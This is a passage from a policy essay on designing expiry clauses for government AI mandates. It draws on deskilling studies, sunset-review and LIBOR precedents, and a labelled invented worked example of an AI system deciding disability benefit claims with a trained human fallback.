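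Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The comparison group had just had more practice, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the gap probably reflects missed practice and lost patience more than lost knowledge. Participants also chose whether to ask for answers or hints, and the less motivated may have preferred answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

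AI use may hinder learning a new skill more than keeping an old one. *Brainrot* (2026) describes research in which people with access to AI understood programming concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. This matters for revoking a mandate because the people who would take over the work in ten years may never have done it.

The best evidence from real workplaces comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill. That study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centers adopted AI and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Margondai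 and colleagues report objections to the study, including that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection.

A Norwegian trial published in June found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found at least one sizable polyp in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent afterward. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

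The Norwegian design is stronger, but its result is only partly reassuring. AI had not raised the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. A benefits office that had handed whole decisions to AI would have relied on it far more. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss of skill.

The evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. They also describe research on airline pilots, who largely kept their manual skills under automation but became worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An office would need those abilities as soon as it took its work back from an AI.

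### How people manage when AI is gone

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to go without AI chatbots for four working days. Some accepted lower standards, some put tasks off, and one adjusted her schedule and worked overtime. Another said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. But several understood their work better when they did it themselves, and some who turned to colleagues found them more helpful than AI. All of them knew that the four days would end, whereas people facing a lapse with no end date could not simply wait it out.

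Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a larger test. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarizes an earlier study of Italian software developers, which found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work over a short period, and that less experienced developers improved. ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it. Less than three years later, METR's programmers were turning down paid work. This is only weak evidence that dependence grew, because one study measured output and the other measured willingness to work without AI.

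Britain also withdrew an algorithm that the government had used during the pandemic to assign grades to students whose exams it had canceled. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recounts how a public outcry forced ministers to replace it with teachers' assessments. Teachers could take over at once because they still knew their students, but after ten years of automated grading, fewer of them would have had practice at grading.

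### How voters react to dependence

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what people think about handing government work to AI. They surveyed a UK sample and analyzed answers from 1,198 people. Each person read three short descriptions, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. The researchers randomly varied who did the work in each description:

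- Human officials did it, as they do now.
- AI did it, with clear benefits.
- AI did it with the same benefits, but the text added a risk: that government would become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise, that people could not fully challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Reading about only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also slightly increased people's sense that they were losing control. That sense averaged 4.14 when officials did the work and 5.43 when the text mentioned dependence, and the share of people above the middle of the scale rose from 45.4 to 81.6 percent. After reading about any one of the three risks, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted the state to use less AI.

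This is good evidence that warnings about AI in government change people's minds, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that people care about reversibility in particular, because warnings about the other two risks had almost the same effect. It also cannot show whether governments become dependent on AI.

Voters would see the benefits of an AI mandate in its first years and might support it. They would notice the dependence on it later, when letting it lapse would do more harm. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". Public opposition would then make it more popular for the legislature to refuse renewal, but a lapse would be just as dangerous.

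### Why AI might be easier to withdraw

A government that replaces an AI system can give the new one the old system's written instructions, test cases and past decisions, whereas much of an agency's knowledge leaves with its staff when the agency closes. The government can also run both systems on the same cases before it switches, which it can rarely do with two agencies. It needs to test the new system as well as copy the records, because two models may decide a borderline case differently under identical instructions.

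Good logs would also help a legislature decide by showing how many people use a function, how often, and which other systems call on it. Legislators usually have to take the delegate's word for this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make government easier to inspect. It proposes a "Model and System Dossier", an expanded official record that auditors could use to check an agency's AI.

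However, the records that make a system easy to replace also help governments keep it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that the rules and paperwork that make AI governable also let a later government take over the machinery and use it for its own ends. It predicts that after a crisis, governments will roll back some uses of AI but seldom all of them. This would create a ratchet effect even if every supplier were easy to replace.

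AI might also make a human fallback easier to rebuild. It could draft a training manual from the logs, give new staff realistic practice cases and check their early decisions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes from an experiment that skill loss depends on how people use AI and that better design can help them keep practicing. Consistent with this, people who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' trial did well. But these experiments used short tasks, and relearning an office's whole job is much harder.

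### Statutory programs and AI mandates compared

Ordinary programs can create dependence quickly too. In 2008 officials were warning of danger when the Protect America Act lapsed, about six months after Congress passed it. Some of the differences from AI lie elsewhere:

| Mandate | Time to dependence | Time to replace | Who can do the work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless foreign surveillance | About six months, by officials' account | Unknown | The same agencies, under existing approvals until March 2027 |
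| Export-Import Bank | Unknown; it had lent for decades | Almost four years to resume large loans | Private lenders and foreign agencies |
| Federal flood insurance | Unknown; it had run for decades | No full replacement planned | Private insurers, in part |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Fifteen months or less | About seven months | Claude during the phase-out, then rival models |
| An AI system whose human staff have left | Unknown | Perhaps weeks for another model, years for people | Another AI system, if one is acceptable |

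The most important difference is whether anyone can still do the work after a lapse. When a statutory program lapses, it loses its legal permission, but its staff are usually still available. UN workers were still in Syria when the Security Council's mandate ended, and the aviation agency could call back the employees it had sent home. When an AI mandate lapses, the people who could do the work may have been gone for years.

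How hard it is to revoke an AI mandate therefore depends on the legislature's reason for revoking it. Suppose a lapse does 1 unit of harm a day. If the legislature objects to one supplier and another model can take over in 30 days, the lapse does 30 units of harm. If it objects to using AI at all, and hiring and training people takes two years, the lapse does 730 units. The same legislature could readily accept the first lapse but refuse to consider the second.

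There is evidence that people adopt AI quickly, perform worse just after losing its help, and grow more reluctant to work without it. It is still an inference that these effects would together make a mandate impossible to revoke, because none of these studies follows an organization that handed a function to AI, lost the staff who did it, and then tried to take the work back. Park and colleagues name two findings that would support their model: a sudden drop in human capability as AI improves, and a recovery much slower than the loss.

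Apart from one strong example, the Pentagon's change of suppliers, the optimistic case also rests on argument. If AI has replaced the staff and the objection is to AI itself, AI mandates will probably become hard to revoke sooner than statutory programs do. They may well be easier to revoke than statutory programs if another supplier could do the work.

### If every substitute had the same fault

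This changes if the available substitutes are AI systems with the same fault that made the legislature want to withdraw the first one. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models were systematically overconfident, typically reporting 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models may have improved, but a government that dropped one of those models for overconfidence would have gained little by switching to another of them.

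Suppose a government has three alternative suppliers, and each has a 20 percent chance of sharing the fault. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three have it is less than 1 percent. If all three built their systems on the same underlying model and the fault comes from that model, the probability is 20 percent. A legislature therefore learns little about whether it has a real alternative by counting suppliers.

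A shared fault would also be harder to notice. Officials often check one AI system by comparing its answers with another's, and two systems that make the same mistake will agree. If AI wrote the training manuals and practice cases for the staff kept as a fallback, new staff could learn the mistake too.

The legislature would then have to choose between keeping the fault, stopping the function and bringing people back. In the example above, the 30-unit lapse would no longer be possible, leaving only the 730-unit one. Only people who had kept doing some of the cases themselves could shorten those two years.

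## Writing an expiry that can be allowed to happen

Drafters can use eight devices to make refusing renewal less dangerous, although they cannot make a future legislature refuse. Some reduce the harm a lapse would do, and others make it harder for anyone to gain by delaying until the deadline. Governments have tried most of them, though seldom together.

### Separate dates for separate powers

The drafter must first decide what expires. When one date covers a whole law, legislators must weigh its worst power against everything else in it, as MPs did with the Coronavirus Act. Unbundled sunsets give separate powers their own expiry dates and votes, so legislators can drop one power and keep the rest.

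Britain's power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge had its own expiry date in the Terrorism Act 2006, which made it easier to judge and to drop. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Terrorism Act 2006 (Disapplication of Section 25) Order* (2010) states that in four years police had held six people for between 27 and 28 days, three of whom were charged. The Home Office still considered the power necessary, but ministers let it lapse six months later without losing the rest of the act.

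Legislators can undo this by putting the renewals back into one bill. Texas schedules separate reviews for 134 state bodies, most of which close unless the legislature renews them. But lawmakers also have to pass a "sunset safety net bill" each session to keep a long list of agencies open. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used that bill as leverage for other legislation he wanted (The Texas Tribune, 2017).

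Patrick let the renewals die, which forced the governor to call a special session. The House then approved them unanimously, the Associated Press (2017) reported, so the ten-week delay had little to do with whether Texas needed the agencies. A single bill that renews many authorities at once is the sign that this device has failed.

Renewal votes can also become routine if there are too many of them. A drafter could give the two or three most disputed powers their own expiry dates and the rest a shared one. Powers that cannot work without each other should expire together.

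### A decision date, with the evidence ready

A legislature that votes on the last day leaves no time to prepare for a refusal. Suppose a replacement takes 300 days to build and each day without the function does one unit of harm. Refusing renewal on the expiry date causes 300 units of harm. Refusing 240 days earlier causes 60, if somebody starts work at once. The law should therefore set a decision date well before the expiry date and specify who must begin preparing if the vote fails.

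Texas does this through its legislative calendar. Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) gives the timetable, which for an agency due to end in 2027 works out as follows:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The agency reports on its own performance | Before September 1, 2025 |
| The commission completes its written review | Before January 1, 2027 |
| The commission holds public hearings | Before February 1, 2027 |
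| The legislature votes | January to June 2027 |
| Abolition takes effect if no renewal has passed | September 1, 2027 |
| The agency must close | September 1, 2028 |

An agency whose renewal fails in June has about three months before abolition and another year to finish its business.

The commission has about 30 staff, who spend three to eight months on each agency, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*. They can attend an agency's closed meetings and read its privileged records, so they do not have to rely on its own account of what it does. The commission is independent of the agencies but not of the legislature, since ten of its twelve members are legislators. This may help explain why the legislature has passed 80 percent of the changes to the law that the commission has recommended since 2001.

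By its own count, the commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programs since 1977. Texas abolished 42 of them and merged 54 into others. Outright abolition therefore followed about 7 percent of reviews, or a somewhat larger share of agencies if the total counts repeat reviews. The process changes agencies far more often than it abolishes them.

The Sunset Advisory Commission must now also assess how each agency uses AI, how it oversees that use, and how AI affects the agency's ability to meet its goals. No criterion covers whether the agency could still do its work without the AI, which a legislator would need to know before voting to withdraw the AI.

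Evidence is inadequate if it arrives too late or comes only from the delegate. Molloy and colleagues recommend an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. They also distinguish a review, which happens at a set time, from monitoring, which collects data while the law is in force. A drafter needs to provide for both, because a reviewer appointed in the law's last year cannot recover data that nobody collected earlier.

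The law should also specify what happens if the report is late. It could, for example, limit the legislature to renewing for no more than six months at a time. A delegate that expects a bad report might welcome a string of six-month renewals, so each renewal should also bar it from taking on new work until the report arrives.

An early decision date fails when everyone treats the expiry date as the real deadline. Texas has rescued agencies between the two dates several times. It did so in 2017 and also in 2009, when the legislature failed to renew the transportation department and other agencies and had to hold a special session. A single rescue may correct an accident, but after several, agencies learn that they don't need to prepare to close.

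### What continues if nobody votes

A drafter can have the authority narrow by default at expiry instead of ending, so the delegate keeps a smaller version until members agree on something else.

The British detention power worked this way. Under section 25 of the 2006 act, the limit would fall from 28 days to 14 unless ministers obtained an order postponing the cut, for up to a year at a time. Parliament approved year-long orders in 2007, 2008 and 2009. In July 2010 the new home secretary, Theresa May, asked for only six months while the government reviewed the law. In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she told MPs that she would then ask for another extension, let the limit fall or propose something new.

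The government let the power to detain people for 28 days before charge lapse, and the limit reverted to 14 days. *Pre-charge detention will revert to 14 days* (2011) reports that a minister announced the change five days before it took effect. The 14-day default meant that ministers could give up 28-day detention without giving up detention before charge. It did not cause their decision, since Parliament had already renewed the 28-day power four times and a change of government mattered at least as much.

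North Carolina applies the same idea to its whole budget. Before 2017, a late budget forced legislators to pass stopgap spending bills. A 2016 law now lets the state keep spending at the previous year's recurring level, according to the UNC School of Government's *What Happens If North Carolina’s State Budget Is Not Enacted*. Public employees get no raises in the meantime, and most one-off spending stops. Once each chamber has passed its own version of the budget, agencies may not fill a vacant job that either version would cut.

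The rule on vacancies could be adapted to other authorities. If either chamber had voted to remove a particular power, the delegate would have to stop using it until the two chambers agreed, but the rest of the authority would continue. One chamber could then suspend the power it objected to without causing a general crisis.

A default is too generous if it preserves everything the delegate's supporters care about, because they then have no reason to negotiate. The warning sign is that the default has taken effect and nobody is working on a bill to replace it.

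### Ending an indispensable function in steps

LIBOR was an interest rate that banks used to price loans and other contracts. A panel of banks reported what they would have to pay to borrow from one another, and an administrator published the results in five currencies and seven loan lengths. At one time an estimated $400 trillion of contracts referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). Stopping it overnight would have left many of those contracts without a way to calculate what people owed.

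By 2017 regulators doubted that LIBOR could last, because too little real borrowing stood behind it. The panel banks agreed to keep reporting until the end of 2021, later extended to June 2023 for US dollars. The FCA, the British financial regulator, lists the end dates, from which one can work out how many of the 35 rates remained:

| After the end of | Rates still published |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 35 |
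| December 2021 | 11 |
| December 2022 | 8 |
| March 2023 | 6 |
| June 2023 | 4 |
| March 2024 | 3 |
| September 2024 | 0 |

This was a wind-down period with fixed steps. Users knew most of the dates well in advance, and the least-used rates could end first. The British regulator extended some dates, but each extension covered only certain rates and had its own end date.

The regulator required the administrator to keep publishing nine of the rates for a time after the panel banks had stopped reporting. These "synthetic" rates, calculated by a different method, served as a transition clause for existing contracts. Firms under British supervision generally could not use them in new contracts. ICE, whose subsidiary published LIBOR, notes that the permission for existing contracts excluded some derivatives.

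The ban on new use did much to make it possible to let the rate end. Better Regulation's *Prohibition on new use where administrator to cease providing critical benchmark* reproduces the legal power, which covered both writing new contracts and adding the rate to old ones. Suppose a quarter of the remaining contracts end each year. If nobody may sign new ones, 56 percent are left after two years and 32 percent after four, whereas the number might never fall if people may keep signing them. Section 702's transition clause, by contrast, keeps entire directives in force.

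LIBOR is an encouraging precedent, but it was easier to end than many public functions. Replacement rates were available, and regulators could set the dates without a vote in a legislature. Even so, the work took seven years from the 2017 warning, and the Bank of England says the whole effort lasted well over a decade.

A wind-down can also fail if it keeps an agency running but lets the law the agency enforces expire. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset Date for Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners* (2019), the Texas House and Senate each passed a bill to renew the state plumbing board in 2019 but could not reconcile the two versions. The board would have had a year to close, but the report warned that the licensing law and every plumber's license would expire on the first day of the wind-down. The board could then have acted only on earlier violations.

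Texas doctors had faced the same problem two years earlier. Without renewal, the medical board would have had time to wind down, but the law governing medical practice would have ended at once, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*. The Texas Tribune (2017) quoted a warning that "anybody, anywhere could call themselves a doctor".

The legal permission, licenses, protection from lawsuits and money should all last as long as the work that depends on them. A drafter can check for gaps by describing the second day after expiry, including whether a licensed plumber may take a job, whether an inspector can enter a building, and who pays the inspector. Texas law handles some of this well by keeping an abolished agency's contracts and debts valid and having the governor choose another agency to meet them.

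### A fallback that has staff and money

Time before an expiry helps only if someone uses it to prepare. A fallback mode is a reduced way of performing the function without the authority or delegate under review. Refusing renewal is a real choice only if the fallback has staff who know the work and a budget that starts when the delegate's does, not just a page in an annex.

The nearest precedent in Texas is the end of its lottery commission in 2025. Reviewers had found that the commission was often passive and had no clear vision for its future. The legislature declined to pass either bill to renew it and instead passed a separate law moving the lottery to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. People could still buy tickets after the commission was abolished. The lottery itself now expires in September 2029 unless the legislature renews it, and the Sunset Advisory Commission will review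 it first.

Texas could do this because it already had a department whose staff licensed and inspected businesses. But that department's own review in 2020–21 had found that decades of taking over new or troubled programs had strained its capacity. A standing fallback can become overloaded if it takes on every failed agency's work. The legislature responded by abolishing 29 kinds of license, which reduced the department's work.

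British ministers kept a draft emergency bill ready after 28-day detention lapsed, which was a less demanding fallback. This suits a power that Parliament can restore in a few days, but it would not help with a function whose trained staff had left. Large US banks have to write plans for their own orderly failure, but those plans still depend on others being able to carry them out.

A fallback usually decays because each year without a lapse makes its staff look unnecessary, so managers leave posts empty or lend people to the delegate. A legislator can check for this by asking when the fallback team last handled a real case from start to finish. If nobody can give a date, the team probably couldn't take over after a lapse.

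### A limit on extensions

A cap on extensions limits the total time the authority can be extended without a new law. It protects against a series of short renewals that each look harmless.

The rules that governed LIBOR had such a cap. As first adopted, *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) let a regulator force an administrator to keep publishing an important rate for up to 12 months at a time and 24 months in all. The current British version, *Mandatory administration of a critical benchmark*, still limits each period to 12 months but allows ten years in total.

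A cap can obviously fail if it is raised, though here raising it was probably useful. The last sterling rate continued for 27 months after its panel ended, slightly longer than the original cap would have allowed, and then stopped. A cap is more likely to hold if the drafter bases it on an estimate of how long replacement will take. A proposal to raise it is worrying when the person making it cannot say what work remains.

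A limit on one body's power to extend an authority may not stop another body from extending it. Two weeks after the renewal of the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners failed, Governor Greg Abbott suspended the board's expiry until May 2021. His order, in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners* (2019), called the board's role "indispensable" and relied on emergency powers from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier.

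Abbott's decision was easy to defend, because both chambers had voted to keep the board and rebuilding after the storm required plumbers. But a governor could use the same power to suspend an expiry that the legislature wanted to take effect. The law that sets an expiry date should specify who may postpone it, for how long, and whether general emergency powers apply.

### Whether a soft expiry changes anything

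The main objection to the devices above is that they make expiry less disruptive. A deadline gets legislators to act because missing it would hurt. If the authority continues in a narrower form, with a transition period and a trained fallback team, members can miss the deadline and blame one another. Supporters of the authority may prefer this to a vote they could lose. A long transition also lets the delegate keep using a power that no current majority has approved.

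North Carolina is good evidence for this objection. Its two-year budget ran out in mid-2025, and Republican legislators could not agree on a new one, largely because they disagreed about tax rates. By March 2026 it was the only state without a budget, according to WFAE's *North Carolina still doesn't have a budget* (2026). Baxley, Hoban and Fredde (2026), in *NC’s first full budget since 2023 reflects transformed health policy landscape*, counted more than 1,000 days since the legislature had last passed one. That figure includes the period the old budget covered, so the automatic default ran for about a year.

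Chris Cooper, a political scientist at Western Carolina University, said in Elon News Network's *North Carolina budget stalemate enters 4th month* (2025) that legislators would have passed a budget "if they thought there were electoral consequences". They could also pass "mini-budgets" for particular needs, which further reduced the pressure to pass a full budget. In The Center Square's *Incentives missing in quest for state budget* (2025), Cooper called going without a budget "the new normal".

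The second half of the objection applies to the transition provisions in surveillance laws. Section 702 collection can continue for nine months after the lapse, and the FBI was still using an exception for old investigations five years after the business-records power expired. Someone who wanted those powers to end could reasonably say that Congress had only partly ended them.

But hard expiries have been carried out less often. In 2009, 2017 and 2019, Texas agencies that people depended on faced closure, and each time someone rescued them. Congress has always raised or suspended the debt limit in time. A threat that nobody will carry out does not discipline the delegate, and it gives leverage to anyone willing to pretend they will carry it out, as Patrick showed. Britain's 28-day power, the Texas lottery commission and LIBOR did end, and in each case something remained to do the essential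 work. They were also easier to give up than a medical board, so having something left in place explains only part of why they were allowed to end.

The setter model helps to show where between the two extremes a drafter should aim. Suppose the delegate now has 50 points of authority, the legislature wants 40, and the person who controls the renewal text wants 80:

| Authority if nobody votes | The most the proposer can get |
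|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 35 | 45 |
| 50 | 50, by blocking any vote |

If everything continues, the proposer waits. The legislature can tolerate a default of 35 because it is close to 40, while the delegate's supporters lose 15 points for as long as they refuse to bargain.

A drafter cannot know what a later legislature will want. If the legislature's ideal falls to 20, a permanent default of 35 would leave the delegate with too much authority, and the delegate's supporters could again block any change. This is a reason to shrink the default on fixed dates, perhaps from 35 to 20 after six months and to zero after a year. Missing the first deadline would then not cause a crisis, and the authority would still end if it was never renewed.

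Who suffers from the delay also matters. North Carolina's default froze the pay of teachers and other public employees, who could not settle the tax dispute. The freeze did eventually help produce a deal. *Gov. Stein signs NC budget as a compromise measure with legislators* (Michels, 2026) reports that raises for teachers and police persuaded the governor to accept a budget he disliked in other ways. But the governor had not caused the stalemate, and employees had waited a year. A better default would first take something from the delegate and its supporters, such as new cases, expansion or fees, and would protect the people who rely on the function.

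The transition should last about as long as it takes to prepare a replacement. If that takes 12 months, a six-month transition will probably end in another emergency renewal, while a three-year one lets everyone put off the work for two years. The delegate often knows best how long replacement would take but has reason to exaggerate, so the independent reviewer should make the estimate.

### What to draft first

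A drafter in an emergency may have only hours, so the list below starts with the provisions that prevent the most harm or would be hardest to add once people depend on the delegate.

With an hour:

1. Name the body that will do the essential work if the delegate stops, and give it staff and money from the first day. Skills that disperse during the term are slow to rebuild, and the other devices mostly buy time for this one.
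2. Let existing activity continue after a lapse until a fixed date, with the licenses, legal protections and funds it needs. Bar new activity.
3. List what the delegate must stop doing on the first day if nobody votes, and what it may continue.

With a week:

4. Give the most disputed power its own expiry date and vote.
5. Require the delegate to keep records from the start, and an independent reviewer to report before the vote. The report should estimate how long replacement would take.
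6. Set the decision date early enough to leave that much time before the transition ends.

With a month:

7. Divide the wind-down into dated steps, starting with the work that is easiest to replace.
8. Cap the total length of extensions and say who may grant them. The cap comes last because the legislature can raise it whenever it likes, and is most likely to do so if the first item was never funded.

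## A worked example: a three-year mandate for an AI system that decides benefit claims

This example and its numbers are invented, except where a sentence names a real agency or study. An agency receives 48,000 claims a year for a disability benefit. From 1 January of year 1, the legislature lets an AI system decide most of them for three years. A trained staff member decides about one claim per working day, or 240 a year. That pace is close to that of US state offices, which decided about 246 disability claims per work year in fiscal 2024, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025).

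### The mandate

In plain terms, the law has seven clauses:

1. The system may sort claims, approve them, refuse them and investigate fraud. These are four separate powers, and each needs its own renewal vote.
2. All four expire on 31 December of year 3. The legislature votes on them by 31 March of that year, nine months earlier.
3. Trained staff decide at least 10 percent of claims, picked at random, without seeing the system's answer.
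4. An independent reviewer checks a sample of decisions by the system and by staff, and reports by 31 January of year 3.
5. If any power is still not renewed after 31 March, the agency starts hiring replacement staff the next day, with money this law sets aside.
6. Without renewal, refusals and fraud investigations end on the expiry date. The system's share of approvals then falls by a quarter every three months. Approving and sorting both end after a year.
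7. People who already receive the benefit keep getting paid, whatever happens to the system.

Governments already treat some of these powers separately. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing AI that has only the sorting power. It picks welfare claims for review while staff make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

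Michigan had to withdraw its computer system's power to make fraud findings. Its unemployment agency re-examined findings made between October 2013 and August 2015 (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, so human involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

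Michigan stopped the automated fraud findings but kept the rest of the computer system. The state later announced that it would spend $78 million on a replacement, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. In December 2023 the old system had still not been replaced (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023)). If ending the fraud findings had required shutting down the whole system, the state might have kept them for years.

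The minimum share in clause 3 leaves people to decide 10 percent of the 48,000 claims, or 4,800, which is enough work to keep 20 people practised. The system refuses about 10 percent of claims, so the same 20 people could take over all the refusals on the first day of a lapse. A promise to keep staff would be weaker, because managers can abandon a promise more easily than a number in a statute. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, said in July 2026 that AI would not replace their claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

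### What the fallback is worth

The fallback consists of the 20 staff, a tested checklist for approving simple claims, and the year of gradual withdrawal. Suppose the system has a 10 percent chance of proving unfit, and that keeping an unfit system for another term would do 100 million of harm. A lapse would cost 480 million without the fallback and 30 million with it.

The 480 million is the estimated harm if the agency had to build a workforce from nothing. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that hiring a disability examiner in New Jersey typically takes nine months, and new examiners generally need about two years before they improve an office's output. A new workforce would therefore take 33 months from the decision to become effective. Nine of those months pass before the mandate expires, and 96,000 claims would pile up in the remaining 24. If the delay does 5,000 of harm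 per claim, the total is 480 million.

Without the fallback, revoking an unfit system would lose 480 million to avoid a loss of 100 million, so the legislature keeps it. Since there is a 10 percent chance that the system is unfit, the expected loss is 10 million. With the fallback, the legislature revokes an unfit system at a cost of 30 million, which lowers the expected loss to 3 million. The fallback is therefore worth up to 7 million per term.

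In general, the value is

p × [min(H, L₀) − min(H, L₁)],

where p is the chance that the system proves unfit, H is the harm from keeping it, and L₀ and L₁ are the lapse costs without and with the fallback. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts, because the legislature would choose the less harmful option.

If each of the 20 staff costs 100,000 a year, the fallback costs 6 million over three years, which makes it barely worth buying.

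### When it is not worth buying

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone. Amounts are in millions.

| Change | Value per term | Worth paying 6? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Yes |
| Chance of proving unfit is 5 percent | 3.5 | No |
| Keeping an unfit system does 40 of harm | 1 | No |
| Keeping an unfit system does 600 of harm | 45 | Yes |
| Lapse cost without the fallback is 200 | 7 | Yes |
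| Lapse cost without the fallback is 50 | 2 | No |
| Lapse cost with the fallback is 90 | 1 | No |

If a lapse without a fallback cost 200 million instead of 480 million, nothing would change, because the legislature would still keep the unfit system. If it cost 50 million, perhaps because another supplier was ready, the legislature could revoke the mandate without a fallback and would gain much less from having one.

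The 20 staff may also account for only part of the 7 million. Suppose the gradual withdrawal alone would reduce the lapse cost to 80 million. The gradual withdrawal would then be worth 2 million and cost almost nothing to write into the law. The staff would add only 5 million, which is less than their pay.

A fallback also makes it easier to revoke a good system by mistake. If the reviewer wrongly fails 5 percent of fit systems, and each mistake causes a lapse that costs 30 million, the expected cost is about 1.35 million (0.9 × 0.05 × 30). That reduces the fallback's value to 5.65 million, just below its price. But the calculation leaves out the stronger bargaining position that a fallback gives the legislature.

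### The renewal

The reviewer reports on time in January of year 3. Auditors have randomly sampled 400 approvals and 400 refusals made by the system, and the same number of each made by staff. They have reread the files and interviewed the claimants again, as US auditors do when they check food benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes that AI cannot detect income from a job the claimant never disclosed, because the file would probably contain no trace of it. An audit that only reread the file would miss the same errors.

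| | System | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 4% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals | 20% | 5% |
| Average time to decide | 2 days | 60 days |

The system is fast and approves claims about as accurately as staff do, but it refuses far too many people who qualify. It refuses 4,320 claims a year, so the gap of 15 percentage points means 648 extra wrong refusals a year, or 1,944 over another three-year term. If each costs the claimant 50,000 in lost benefits and hardship, the harm is about 97 million. Allowing only for sampling error, the figure could be from 68 million to 126 million. Even the low end is more than twice the cost of letting the mandate lapse with the fallback in place.

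In February the agency asks for a five-year renewal with two new powers. The system would see claimants' bank records, and it could suspend payments while it investigated fraud. The agency argues that most wrong refusals happen because the system lacks information. Bank records may supply that information, and the reviewer could test this by rerunning old refusals with the records included, if the claimants consent. But suspending payments would not help anyone whose claim the system had wrongly refused.

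A trial should come before the legislature grants either power. Amsterdam piloted a welfare-fraud model that it had spent years trying to make fair. The model was biased and no better than caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, and the city shelved it in autumn 2024. Ending the project was easier because the city had not yet replaced its caseworkers.

One chamber votes to renew only the system's authority to sort and approve claims, while the other votes for everything the agency wants. Both would let the system keep approving claims, but each withholds its agreement to gain leverage over the powers they disagree about. The decision date passes on 31 March without a renewal, and on 1 April the agency starts hiring 18 people. The chambers could still agree before the end of the year, but they do not.

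### The wind-down, day by day

Day 1 is 1 January of year 4.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system stops refusing claims and investigating fraud. Human investigators take over its open cases. The 20 experienced staff stop deciding a random tenth of claims and take every claim the system would not approve. |
| 2–90 | The system sorts all new claims and approves the simple ones. The 18 recruits train with the checklist. |
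| 91–180 | Recruits approve a quarter of the simple claims, and the system approves the rest. |
| 181–270 | Recruits approve half. |
| 271–365 | Recruits approve three-quarters. The system sorts and approves its last claims on day 365. |
| 366 | The system is off. The experienced staff decide the hard claims, and the former recruits approve the simple ones. |

The checklist is quicker and less thorough than a full decision. If each person handles ten claims per working day, 18 people can approve the 43,200 simple claims that arrive each year.

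Recruits could practice by checking the system's approvals. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, a fairly broad check of a food-benefit case took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. At that pace, checking a year's 43,200 approvals would take 5,400 hours, or a year's work for three to four people. But quick checks miss many errors. In his simulation, a ten-minute check of one part of a case has only a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors there.

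Training is the part of the plan most likely to fail. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that experienced examiners often have to stop or reduce their own casework to teach new ones. If teaching takes a quarter of the 20 staff's time, they will leave 100 hard claims undecided each month, and 1,200 people will be waiting by day 365. The money in clause 5 should therefore also pay for a few retired examiners to teach.

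Clause 7 protects people who already receive the benefit, but not people trying to claim on day 1. Britain faced a similar situation in November 2026, when the DWP took some online services offline after a cyber incident and said that regular payments would continue (DWP, 2026). Some claimants still reported missed or late payments, and the department moved 600 civil servants to phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The main welfare platform came back after six days, but pension and disability services were still offline (Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*).

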